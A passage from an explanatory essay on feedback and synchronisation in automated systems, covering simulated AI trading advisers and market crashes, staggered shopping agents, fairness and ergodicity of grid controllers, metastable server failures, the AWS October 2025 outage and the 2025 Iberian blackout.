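| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| A cap on the advisers' total daily trading once it becomes heavy | −35% (±4) |
| Different risk settings for different accounts | −52% (±6) |
| Spread trades, cap and different settings together | −63% (±4) |

Using more providers did not reduce the damage, even though the advisers' views were so similar that they amounted to only about two independent opinions. An adviser who likes one company usually buys its shares with money from selling another's, so shared opinions crowd clients into the same companies without making them all leave the market. The damage came from the risk checks. The accounts that react to volatility all measure it in the same way, so they cut their holdings of every company at once and cause market-wide selling.

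The best remedy depended on the rule. When every account reacted to volatility, varying the settings cut extreme falls by 65 percent and slower trading cut them by 19 percent. When every account reacted to its own losses, slower trading cut them by 34 percent, while varying the settings had no clear effect. According to Kohli, this is because clients' losses already reach the limit at different times, since some hold more shares than others. The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients, but the strongest noise cost them more than 2 percent a year, mainly through needless trading.

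Having several providers did help when one of them failed. Kohli gave the advisers a false piece of bad news for five days. When it reached only the clients of the dominant provider, which had 80 percent of the accounts, the market fell by 1.05 percent. When it reached only the clients of one of ten equal providers, the market fell by 0.19 percent. When every provider received it, the number of providers made almost no difference.

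Feedback played a fairly small part in this. Kohli uses the same amplification formula as the electricity model, in which a fall grows by a factor of 1/(1 − gain). In an especially severe version, where every account had a risk check and prices responded more strongly to heavy selling, he estimated a gain of only 0.06, which would make a fall about 6 percent deeper. Most of the harm in the simulation therefore seems to come from accounts reacting together to the same outside shock rather than to each other. However, an average can hide stronger feedback during a crash, and Kohli expects the gain to rise when markets become volatile.

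He also replayed real crises with the advisers managing 10 percent of the market. In his set of shares, the 40 percent fall of early 2020 became almost 9 percentage points deeper. The slower decline of 2008 became slightly shallower, because the advisers sold early and bought again before the bottom.

Kohli is an independent researcher working alone, and nobody has checked these results against real trading by AI advisers, because hardly any data on it exist. His advisers follow fixed rules instead of reasoning as a language model would. He also leaves out traders who might anticipate the selling and either buy into it or sell first and make it worse. The ranking of the remedies is more believable than the exact percentages, because it fits the mechanism and the combined remedy still cut extreme falls by 59 to 70 percent under 14 other sets of assumptions.

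### Shopping agents that switch together

Shoppers could switch back and forth between two shops, as the route app's users did between two roads. Suppose 1,000 households each have an AI agent that buys their groceries every week from whichever of two shops was cheaper the week before. Each shop's software charges $10 for a basket plus $1 for every 100 customers it has that week. If all the agents check prices every week, the households switch shops together and always pay $20 each, although they would pay $15 each if they split evenly between the shops.

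Suppose the agents follow the same rule as before, but only a tenth of each shop's customers have their agents check prices each week, so at most a tenth can leave at once. Even if everyone starts at one shop, the customers are split almost evenly within about two months. After that, each shop's count moves between roughly 474 and 526, and prices stay within 30 cents of $15. Staggering the checks makes the swings about nineteen times smaller, even though the agents have no better model or data.

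It's less clear who would arrange the staggering. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, sorts AI agents by who can set rules for them. One company can control all the agents it runs, and several companies can agree on rules for a shared marketplace. The open internet has no central authority, and Reid and colleagues expect failures there to appear at the scale of whole populations, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. In the grocery example, each household's agent does what its owner asked, and neither shop can tell the other's customers when to check prices.

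### How much trading agents do now

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that AI agents could amplify volatility in a stressed market if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers". She also said that trading firms, for now, mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

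The Bank is still trying to find out whether the condition in her warning holds. It is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find which features of an agent's design lead to herding. In April, Insurance Journal (2026) had reported that the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The safeguards Breeden mentioned include market-wide circuit breakers and kill switches.

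Breeden's description covers trading firms and may not apply to private investors. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62 percent said they used AI tools for investment decisions. Most of them presumably still place their own orders, so this isn't automated control. But people who ask the same chatbot about a piece of bad news may all sell that afternoon.

### Could AI make decisions more varied?

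AI could also reduce synchronisation by giving each investor advice that fits their own situation, whereas today many follow the same newspaper or the same friend. It could add buyers to a falling market, since software can trade at any hour and doesn't panic. Investors have also moved together without AI. In 1987, they had between $60 billion and $90 billion in "portfolio insurance", which used formulas to sell shares as prices fell, and these sales contributed to that year's crash. The effect of AI should therefore be compared with the behaviour of real investors, who have never acted independently of one another.

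The language model results in *Ex Machina* support part of this case. The models made different choices where Q-learning agents all made the same one, and a risk of default did not make them leave a sound fund. If AI advisers reason separately about hard questions, their decisions may still vary somewhat even when they all use the same model.

In Kohli's simulation, varied opinions did not prevent market-wide falls. When advisers acted strongly on their views, the extreme fall was larger with fully independent views (2.05 percent) than with a single shared provider (1.44 percent). That result depends partly on how he assumes prices respond to trading. It is more certain that a thousand advisers can disagree about every company and still sell on the same day if each has a rule to cut risk when volatility passes a similar level.

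The claim about extra buyers is harder to judge. High-frequency traders did buy during the flash crash, but only up to their small limits, and they stopped when buyers were most needed. AI traders with more money and no rule forcing them to sell could do better. Neither simulation includes such traders, so neither rules out that AI would steady a real market.

Real trading records could settle much of this, but regulators would first have to decide what to collect. Anand and colleagues want firms to disclose what types of AI they use. Kohli proposes measuring the combined trades of AI-managed accounts, without revealing any single client's. In his simulations, an index based on combined trades, their effect on prices, and volatility in the first half of each run explained 56 percent of the variation in extreme falls in the second half, while the concentration of AI providers explained none.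 A list of which company uses which model would show who is exposed if one provider fails, but it could easily miss a thousand accounts that use different models but follow the same instruction to sell.

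## Steady in total, unpredictable for the individual

Suppose two neighbours have electric heaters on a line that can supply only one of them. Every ten minutes a controller measures the load and compares it with the target of one heater. It then broadcasts a probability equal to half the size of the error, and each heater switches on or off with that probability. If both heaters are off, each has a 50 percent chance of coming on. Once exactly one is running, the error is zero, so neither heater switches again and the line stays at its target load while one household goes without heat.

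Fioravanti and colleagues analyzed this loop for two users of any shared resource. They also simulated 100 users sharing 50 units under a similar rule, and users who started with a unit kept a larger average share than those who didn't. The total doesn't oscillate or diverge, so an operator who watches only the total would think the loop works well.

One suggested remedy is to keep the switching probability above zero even when there is no error. If the controller always adds one percentage point to that probability, the heater that is on eventually changes, and in the long run each is on half the time. The drawback is that both heaters or neither will be on about 4 percent of the time.

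### What predictability means

Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues (2018), in *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles*, call a loop predictable if each person's average use settles at a fixed value that does not depend on how the system started. For one person, the average is

(use at step 0 + use at step 1 + … + use at step k) ÷ (k + 1)

and it must approach the same number from every start as k grows. The start includes which heaters were on and any numbers in the controller's memory. In the neighbours' original loop each average does settle, at 0 or 1, but which household gets the 1 depends on whose heater was running at the start, or on luck if neither was.

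An electricity supplier may offer contracts that give customers a discount for letting it interrupt their heating. If the loop is unpredictable, the supplier can't tell a customer how often she will lose power, even if it knows exactly how much power all its customers will use together.

The mathematical property behind this is ergodicity. A system is uniquely ergodic if the share of time it spends in each state settles to the same long-run values from any start. For example, whatever order a pack of cards starts in, repeated shuffling puts the ace of spades on top about once in 52 shuffles. In *Predictability and Fairness in Social Sensing*, Ghosh, Mareček and colleagues (2020) point out that the start of such a system stops mattering in the long run and that engineers can trust their simulations of it. Without ergodicity, a simulation from one start can be a poor guide to what happens from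 another.

### Integral action never forgets

Integral action, which adds up past errors, removes the small lasting error that a simple cruise control leaves. Engineers like it because it does this without their having to know how strongly people respond. The proportional-integral (PI) controller is a common form that also reacts to the present error. Fioravanti and colleagues simulated this version:

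new signal = old signal + 0.1 × (present error + 4 × previous error)

Some of the researchers had used a PI controller in a scheme for hybrid cars. A city measures its air pollution and broadcasts a price, and each car switches to electric mode with a probability that depends on the price. The researchers had not expected PI control to cause trouble for individuals, and they still consider it a reasonable choice for such schemes.

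The trouble arises because the rule carries the old signal forward in full. If two identical controllers start with signals 100 apart and then receive the same errors, their signals stay 100 apart forever. A "lag" controller keeps only 99 percent of the old signal at each step, so the gap between the signals of two such controllers halves about every 69 steps.

### The theorem and its proof

Fioravanti and colleagues proved that a loop with integral action can't be uniquely ergodic if it meets these conditions:

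- Each person chooses among a finite number of levels of use, such as on and off.
- People choose at random, with probabilities that depend only on the signal and change continuously with it.
- The controller is linear, and sees the total or a moving average of recent totals.
- All possible errors are whole multiples of some smallest amount.

The condition on errors holds whenever every number in the system is a ratio of whole numbers, as in ordinary computer arithmetic.

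To see why the theorem holds, suppose ten people can each be on or off, the target is five, and the controller averages the last two totals. Every error is then a multiple of 0.5. If the controller's sum of errors starts at 0, it is always a multiple of 0.5. If it starts at 0.2, it is always 0.2 more than a multiple of 0.5, such as 0.7 or −0.3. The two sums therefore always differ by at least 0.2. In a uniquely ergodic system, runs from different starts could be paired so that they converge. These runs can't converge, so no single long-run pattern can hold for both.

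However, a gap of 0.2 in the controller's memory may hardly affect anyone. If all ten people respond to the signal in the same way, integral action still holds the average total at five, and by symmetry each person is on half the time. So the theorem shows that predictability isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't prove that anyone's share depends on the starting conditions. It also applies only when people choose from a fixed set of options. If they could vary their use by any amount, the errors would not fall on a grid and this proof would not apply.

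A real controller may also fail to behave as the theorem predicts if the grid of possible sums is finer than the computer's rounding precision. Fioravanti and colleagues leave that question open.

### Ten agents and two starting points

Their main simulation, which has ten agents and a target of five active at a time, shows a much larger effect. Five agents (group A) tend to switch on when the signal is high, and the other five (group B) when it is low. The table gives the chances of switching on, calculated from the published formulas, away from the narrow transitions at 1 and 5.

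| Signal | Chance that each A agent is on | Chance that each B agent is on | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 2% | 98% | 5 |
| Between 1 and 5 | 2% | 3% | 0.25 |
| Above 5 | 97% | 3% | 5 |

The controller can therefore reach its target by serving almost only group A or almost only group B. Fioravanti and colleagues ran the simulation 2,000 times, starting the controller's memory at either 50 or −50. The PI controller kept the average total on target, but the average for an agent in group A depended entirely on the starting value. According to the table, the agent would be on 97 percent of the time if the memory started at 50 and 2 percent of the time if it started at −50.

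This result occurs because two separate ranges of the signal balance the total. The grid argument can't explain it, because 50 and −50 are both multiples of 0.5. Within either range the errors average zero, so only chance moves the signal, typically by less than 10 over 1,000 steps. By a rough calculation, a signal that started at −50 would need tens of thousands of steps to drift up to 1. The resulting shortage would push it past 5, and group A would take over. With a step every five minutes, group A could wait for months.

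A large effect of this kind needs people who respond in opposite directions. If everyone used less as the price rose, only one price would give the right total, and each person's share should be similar wherever the system started. Opposite responses are possible in practice, since some of Minnesota's drivers may have entered the toll lane because its price was high. Devices that keep their current setting until a signal changes it, like the neighbours' heaters, can also make the shares depend on the starting point, even if they all follow the same rule.

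With the lag controller, both starts led to the same long-run average for each agent, but the total had a lasting error. The leak removes 1 percent of the signal at every step, so some error has to remain to replace what is lost. Here the average total would be roughly 4.9 instead of 5. Giving up integral action also makes it harder to cancel some outside disturbances.

Fioravanti and colleagues also proved that a loop is uniquely ergodic if the effects of the past on both its controller and its averaging fade over time, every option always has at least some minimum probability, and the people or devices can't get stuck in one of their internal states. The extra percentage point in the heater example meets the condition on minimum probability.

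### Virtual power plants

A "virtual power plant" is a group of batteries, solar panels, heaters and other devices that one company coordinates so that grid operators can treat them as a single plant. European law requires "fair rules" for such companies. *Predictability and Fairness in Load Aggregation and Operations of Virtual Power Plants* (Mareček, Roubalík and colleagues, 2021) applies predictability to these companies, requiring that a customer's long-run prices and interruptions not depend on, for example, how much electricity she was using at some past moment.

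Energy losses in power lines aren't proportional to the load, a case the earlier theorems did not cover. Mareček and colleagues proved that a feedback loop with such losses can still be predictable. Their proof places conditions on the customers and also requires that two copies of the controller receiving the same measurements end up sending the same signal, whatever states they started in.

Many controllers also have a dead band, a range of small errors they ignore to spare equipment from constant switching. Difonzo, Roubalík and Marecek (2023), in *Predictability and Fairness in Load Aggregation with Deadband*, simulated 20 devices on a small grid and 50 on a standard test grid. The PI and lag controllers both kept the total steady, but the effect of the controller's initial state faded only with the lag controller. A wider dead band made it fade more slowly, because the controller responded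 less often.

This evidence comes from proofs and simulated grids, so it doesn't show how much real customers' shares depend on the controller's starting state. An operator could test this by resetting the controller's memory to random values on known dates, then comparing how often each customer loses power after each reset. If some customers do persistently better after high values and others after low ones, the loop is unpredictable for individual customers in practice.

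### Equal impact as a regulatory test

Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, propose that regulators judge AI systems by their effects on people over repeated use. They borrow two standards from American civil rights law. Equal treatment means that everyone should get the same response in a single pass around the feedback loop. Equal impact means that each person's long-run average outcome should not depend on the starting conditions and should be the same for everyone, or for everyone in a class, such as people with similar incomes.

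The two standards can conflict. Suppose a lender offers $50,000 to everyone who has never defaulted. This treats people equally, but those with low incomes will default more often and gradually lose access to credit. A limit of three times salary treats people differently, but it may let poorer borrowers repay and build a good record.

Zhou and colleagues ran five simulations of a lender that offered 1,000 households mortgages of 3.5 times their income. Incomes came from American census figures for three racial groups from 2002 to 2020. All households got a mortgage in the first two years. The lender then retrained a simple scoring model every year on past defaults and on whether income was above $15,000. Average default rates fell to a similar level across households and racial groups.

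This is weak evidence that the lender achieved equal impact. The simulation draws a new income for each household every year, so a household that is poor one year will probably be better off the next. Real poverty lasts longer, so differences between households' default records would persist. The measure also counts only defaults on loans the lender offered, so two groups could have equal default rates even if the lender refused one of them far more often.

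Regulators who want to apply such a test can use the free software in *humancompatible.interconnect* (Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues, 2025), which checks a model of a loop. The main check compares two copies of the system that start in different states and make the same random choices. If the distance between them shrinks on average by at least some fixed percentage per step, whatever the two starting states, the model is uniquely ergodic. The software estimates the shrinkage from simulations, so it could miss a pair of starting states that stay apart. Nazarov and colleagues also say the estimate is hard to scale up, and discuss large neural networks as the difficult case.

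A regulator would still need a realistic model of how people respond. The models of Fioravanti and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues assume that users don't influence one another directly. *Optimal Policy Design for Repeated Decision-Making under Social Influence* (2025) proves ergodicity for a model in which they do influence one another, but only when the nudge stays constant. The proof therefore doesn't cover a controller that keeps adjusting the nudge in response to what people do.

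### Is a predictable share a fair one?

Fioravanti and colleagues treat fairness as a separate, optional requirement, for example that everyone has the same long-run average. Their simulation shows why it has to be separate, since the lag controller's leak made each agent's share predictable but left the shares extremely unequal. Under that controller, the signal ends up mostly above 5 from either starting point. According to the table, the A agents are then on more than 90 percent of the time and the B agents about 3 percent.

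An equal chance also doesn't guarantee an equal share. If both neighbours' heaters are off at the start, each household is equally likely to get the heat, but whichever one gets it keeps it permanently. The school in the earlier example creates a similar problem if it randomly draws a prediction model for each student only once. Even equal shares can be unfair if one neighbour is ill and needs more warmth.

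Even if shares become equal in the long run, that may happen too late to help. If the lag controller acts every five minutes, the effect of its starting state halves in under six hours. For a lender with the same leak that made one decision a year, the halving would take 69 years. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) distinguishes fair decisions at each step from fair outcomes in the limit, and argues that the best definition depends on how people's behaviour changes over time. Insisting on fairness at each step can also do harm. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) cites a 2018 finding that equalising loan approvals between groups in a single round can leave the disadvantaged group worse off in the long run.

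People may not stay in a system for the long run. Chen and Xu (2026), in *Fairness as an Investment*, model a virtual power plant whose customers become more or less willing to take part depending on how it has treated them. In their model, fairer allocation kept more customers available when electricity was expensive, which raised the operator's long-run profit. An operator might therefore have a commercial reason to consider individual shares even when the total is already on target.

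## Tight coupling and failures that outlast their cause

If a shop's card reader breaks, the cashier can take cash, and the shop next door is unaffected. But when a high-voltage line fails, its current moves to other lines almost instantly, even if they lack the capacity to carry it. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this difference part of a theory of accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which sorts systems along two dimensions.

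- Tight coupling means that a system has little slack. Its steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little spare time, stock or staff to absorb a failure before it reaches the next part.
- Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that staff can't quickly see or understand, often because the parts share a pipe, a power supply or a room.

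Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately. A dam is tightly coupled because escaping water can't be called back, but simple because the water's path is easy to predict. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait a few days.

Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which had both properties. After a pump failure, a relief valve opened to let out pressure and then stuck open. Operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but this meant only that the valve had been sent the command to close. Other instruments suggested that the reactor held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

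Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought the structure of complex, tightly coupled systems makes them unavoidable, not because they are frequent. He argued that the two properties need opposite kinds of organisation. Complex systems need people on the spot who can investigate and improvise, while tightly coupled systems need an immediate, drilled response under central command. Extra safety devices help less than one would hope, because each adds new interactions.

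### Two replies to Perrow

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to have both properties yet rarely had accidents. "The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization" (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where jets land minutes apart on a short deck crowded with fuel and weapons. In quiet periods the crew follows the ordinary chain of command. During landings, authority moves to whoever knows the job best, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The crew could therefore switch between the two ways of working that Perrow thought incompatible.

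The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. None had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, which seems to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found a long series of near misses, some of which came from the safety measures themselves. In 1968, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the early-warning radar in Greenland that it was there to monitor.

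The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that both sides confuse safety with reliability. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats accidents as failures of control, in which the people and machines in charge of a process don't keep it within safe limits. Every controller relies on a model of the process, and if that model is wrong or out of date, the controller can do harm even when nothing has broken. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the sensors and software worked as specified, but the software treated a jolt from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

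Leveson argues that designers can prevent such accidents by looking for dangerous interactions beforehand and ruling them out. She and her colleagues also argued that some of the Berkeley group's cases were less tightly coupled than they looked. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft miles apart so that one pilot's mistake doesn't endanger the next plane.

Perrow's claim is hard to test because he gives no unit for either dimension and no rate at which accidents should happen. Twenty years without an accident could mean that he was wrong or that the accident hasn't happened yet. Leveson's approach is more useful to designers, but they still have to foresee the interaction. The Berkeley findings probably apply least well to automated control, because they depend on experienced people who have time to step in.

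### An overload that keeps itself going

Computer scientists have described one kind of failure in tightly coupled systems more exactly. Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, introduced the term "metastable failure" for an overload that continues after its trigger has gone, because the system's own response keeps the load high. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, summarise the three states in this framework:

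- Stable: the load is low enough for the system to recover from a temporary overload by itself.
- Vulnerable: the system handles its load, but a temporary overload can tip it into lasting failure.
- Metastable failure: the system stays overloaded and does almost no useful work, even after the trigger has gone.

In this example, a website's server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. If a request fails, the program that sent it tries again a second later, up to three tries in all. For simplicity, we assume an overloaded server answers nothing in time, because every request waits too long in the queue. In the table, a fault stops the server during second 1 only. From second 10 to second 12, operators admit only 300 new requests a second.

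| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 to 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New requests | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 800 |
| Repeats | 0 | 0 | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,100 | 600 | 0 |
| Total load | 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 1,900 | 1,400 | 900 | 800 |
| Answered | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 800 |

The fault is over by second 2, but the repeated requests overload the server, and their failure leads to more repeats. From then on the server works at full speed on requests whose senders have already given up. Because of this positive feedback, the same server with the same 800 visitors a second can serve all of them or none, depending on what happened earlier.

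While every request fails, the load is three times the demand, so the overload ends only when demand falls below 1,000 ÷ 3, or about 333 requests a second. If the operators had admitted 400 requests a second, the load would have stayed at 1,200, which is above the capacity of 1,000.

Huang and colleagues concluded from their experiments that vulnerability is a matter of degree, and that the size and duration of the trigger also matter. In the example, at a demand of 400, the server recovers from a one-second fault because the repeats raise the load to only 800. After a two-second fault, the load reaches 1,200 and the server stays overloaded.

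Repeated requests sustain the overload only because the server wastes capacity when it is too busy. If it always answered 1,000 requests a second and immediately refused the rest, it would recover from any brief fault, since only 800 new requests arrive each second.

An overload can also outlast its cause without repeated requests. Charapko (2024), in *It is OK to be Metastable*, describes a server with the same capacity and a normal load of 750. A burst of requests lengthens its queue, which fills its memory. The server then spends more time clearing memory and less time processing the queue. In his example, the load has to fall below 500 before the server recovers.

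Operators accept this risk because avoiding it is expensive. Keeping the server in the table stable at all times would take about 2.4 times as much capacity. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90 percent of requests, the two together can handle 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

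People become part of this loop when they reload a page that won't open. Programs also repeat failed requests automatically, which can sustain an overload even when no one is reloading pages.

### How often it happens

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 likely cases of failures that outlasted their cause, at companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They added one from inside Twitter. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the failures. In about 45 percent, a trigger was an engineer's error, such as a faulty update, or a hidden bug, and about 35 percent involved a surge in load. Engineers recovered by cutting the load directly in more than 55 percent of cases. The outages often lasted between 4 and 10 hours, and one lasted over three days.

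These figures don't show how common metastable failure is overall, because companies publish reports mainly on serious outages, many reports lack detail, and the researchers marked several cases as only plausible. Better evidence comes from Amazon's cloud business, where at least 4 of 15 major outages over a decade were metastable failures.

Marc Brooker, an engineer at that business, welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well (Brooker, 2021). His criticism is fair, but engineers still can't easily predict the next failure. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining queueing theory, simulations and stripped-down copies of a service to find the conditions under which the service becomes vulnerable.

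### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and software to other organisations. On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outage centred on its Northern Virginia region lasted about fourteen and a half hours, although engineers repaired the original fault in just over two and a half. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the automated management of internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

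Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in a directory. One piece of software, the Planner, monitors the machines that receive DynamoDB's traffic and regularly writes a new plan for which addresses the directory should list. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put these plans into effect, so that the system keeps working if one copy fails. On the night of the outage, two of the copies got in each other's way:

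1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan with its own, which was by now very old.
4. The second Enactor ran its routine clean-up, which deletes very old plans, and so deleted the plan in use.

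At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the directory entry for DynamoDB in the region became empty. The deletion also left the system in a state that the Enactors couldn't repair, so engineers had to repair it by hand. Perrow's theory fits this accident well, because the company had added extra copies of the Enactor for reliability, and the accident could not have happened with only one. Leveson's theory also fits well, because the first Enactor acted on out-of-date information. A second check just before it replaced the plan would have made the accident much less likely.

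The directory was correct again by 2:25 a.m., but by then another problem had built up. AWS manages its physical servers through "leases", which a management program has to renew every few minutes by checking each server. The checks relied on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for hours, and servers without a lease could not accept new work. When DynamoDB came back, the program had so many leases to renew that its attempts expired before it could finish them, and it queued new attempts, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

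Suppose the program handles 100 servers a minute in order of arrival, and each request expires after ten minutes. If 5,000 servers send requests at once, only the first 1,000 succeed. The other 4,000 send new requests, which join the queue behind the expired ones. The program needs another 40 minutes to work through the expired requests, and by then the new ones have expired too.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began to limit incoming work and restart the machines running the program, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease. This closely fits the definition of a metastable failure, since the overload outlasted its trigger and ended only when people reduced the load.

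The recovery caused a third problem. The company's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, regularly check whether those machines are healthy. New machines came into service before their network settings had reached them, so checks alternately failed and passed, and the software kept removing healthy machines and putting them back. The switching put extra load on the checking system, which slowed down and triggered further removals. At 9:36 a.m. engineers broke this feedback loop by turning off automatic removal, which ended the oscillation, and the connection errors stopped.

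AWS's customers lost many services, and so did their own customers. People who rang companies using Amazon's call-centre software heard busy tones, error messages or silence. AWS's customers could not open a support case for almost three hours. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but the account data it relied on wrongly blocked legitimate users. Prime's video streaming, Amazon Music and the messaging app Signal also failed, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

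Nothing in AWS's account suggests that customers' behaviour kept the failure going. The feedback loops ran between programs, and people were involved mainly as the engineers who interrupted them. Nobody outside AWS can fully check the account, but it is detailed and doesn't make the company look good. Afterwards AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, and to accept less new work when queues are long.

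### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity in a collapse that took about 90 seconds. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load and Portugal 5,900, and that restoring it took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

Grid operators have to control both frequency and voltage. Frequency, which should be 50 hertz (cycles per second) across Europe, rises when generators supply more than people use and falls when they supply less. Voltage varies from place to place and tends to rise on lines that carry little power. Generators can hold it down by absorbing "reactive power", which moves back and forth through the network without doing useful work.

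An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, reconstructed the events:

- 12:03 to 12:07 and 12:19 to 12:21: power, voltage and frequency oscillated in two separate episodes. Operators calmed the swings by reducing Spain's exports to France and bringing more lines into service. But these steps left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.
- From 12:32: voltage climbed again, and power plants in southern Spain began to disconnect.
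- Just after 12:33: as more plants disconnected, the frequency fell, and automatic systems cut off some customers to restore the balance. This lightened the lines and raised the voltage further.
- 12:33:21 to 12:33:24: the main lines to France disconnected, and the Iberian grid collapsed.

The disconnections formed a positive feedback loop. Power plants disconnect when the voltage is too high, to protect their equipment. Several of the plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage for the rest. Many Spanish solar and wind plants also absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, instead of adjusting to the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less even if the voltage was already too high, so the grid lacked some of the negative feedback it needed.

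The panel's final report, as summarised by ENTSO-E (2026), attributes the outage to a combination of factors, including the oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid reductions in output and differences in how operators regulate voltage. According to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026), the outage raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy, but the Spanish government and some experts rejected those doubts. The evidence offers only limited support for blaming renewables. The solar and wind plants could have helped to control the voltage if the rules had required it, and with stronger voltage control the first disconnections might not have spread.

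In the half hour before the collapse, operators' response to the oscillations made the voltage problem harder to manage. The final minute and a half was too short for anyone to make a considered decision, so what happened then was purely technical. Households contributed without taking any action, through their small solar installations. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* describes manufacturers' data showing that many small installations had disconnected because of high voltage. They could disconnect even when the voltage on the main transmission lines was within its limits.

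### Germany's 50.2-hertz problem

A protective setting that is harmless in one machine can be dangerous when a million machines share it. From the mid-2000s, German technical rules required small solar installations to disconnect as soon as the grid's frequency rose above 50.2 hertz. The inverter, which converts a panel's output for use on the grid, controls this disconnection. While solar power was rare, disconnecting it during a disturbance kept it from interfering with the operators' work.

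By 2011 Germany had so many solar panels that on a sunny day their inverters could have removed far more than 3,000 megawatts at once, the largest sudden loss for which the continental European grid keeps fast reserves. Disconnecting at high frequency was negative feedback, since a high frequency means too much supply, but the gain was so high that a slight surplus of electricity could have become a severe shortage within a second. If the inverters had then reconnected at the same time, the frequency could have shot up again.

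This was a realistic danger. In November 2006 the European grid split into three parts, and the frequency rose above 51 hertz in the north-eastern part, which included some of Germany. Germany had much less solar power then.

Under rules that took effect in 2012, new inverters reduce their output gradually above 50.2 hertz, by 40 percent for each hertz. At 50.3 hertz, 10,000 megawatts of solar power would fall by 400 megawatts, while the old rule would have cut all 10,000. The government also ordered changes to roughly 300,000 existing installations. Households' only part in the loop was buying the panels, so the problem was purely technical, and Germany fixed it before it caused a blackout.

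### Data centres that left the grid together

The same problem later appeared among electricity users. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States. Roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand then disappeared, all of it from data centres in an area where many are concentrated. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, explains the cause in its *Incident Review*.

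Many faults on power lines are brief, so automatic controls usually reconnect a line soon after it disconnects. This time the fault was permanent. Equipment at both ends of the line repeatedly tried to reconnect it, resulting in six faults in 82 seconds. The line's protection correctly cleared each fault in less than a tenth of a second, but each one cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

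Data centres switch to batteries or other backup power when the voltage dips, and many return to the grid as soon as it recovers. Some also count the dips, and typically stay on backup power after three within a minute until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts disconnected then and stayed off for hours. If the dips had been more than 30 seconds apart, no three would have fallen within a minute.

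Automatic retries turned one fault into a bigger disturbance, as happens with repeated requests to a server. The grid stayed safe, but its frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, and operators had to bring the voltage down.

Two years later it happened on a much larger scale. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, reported that about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre demand disconnected without warning on 22 July 2026, almost 4 percent of its load. In Dominion Energy's preliminary account, a line fault in Northern Virginia first caused 2,970 megawatts to disconnect. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. (The two figures add up to slightly more than the overall estimate.) This was a positive feedback loop like the one in Spain, but it stopped after one round. The second wave was 37 percent as large as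 the first. If each wave had been larger than the one before, the disconnections would have continued until few data centres were left on the grid.

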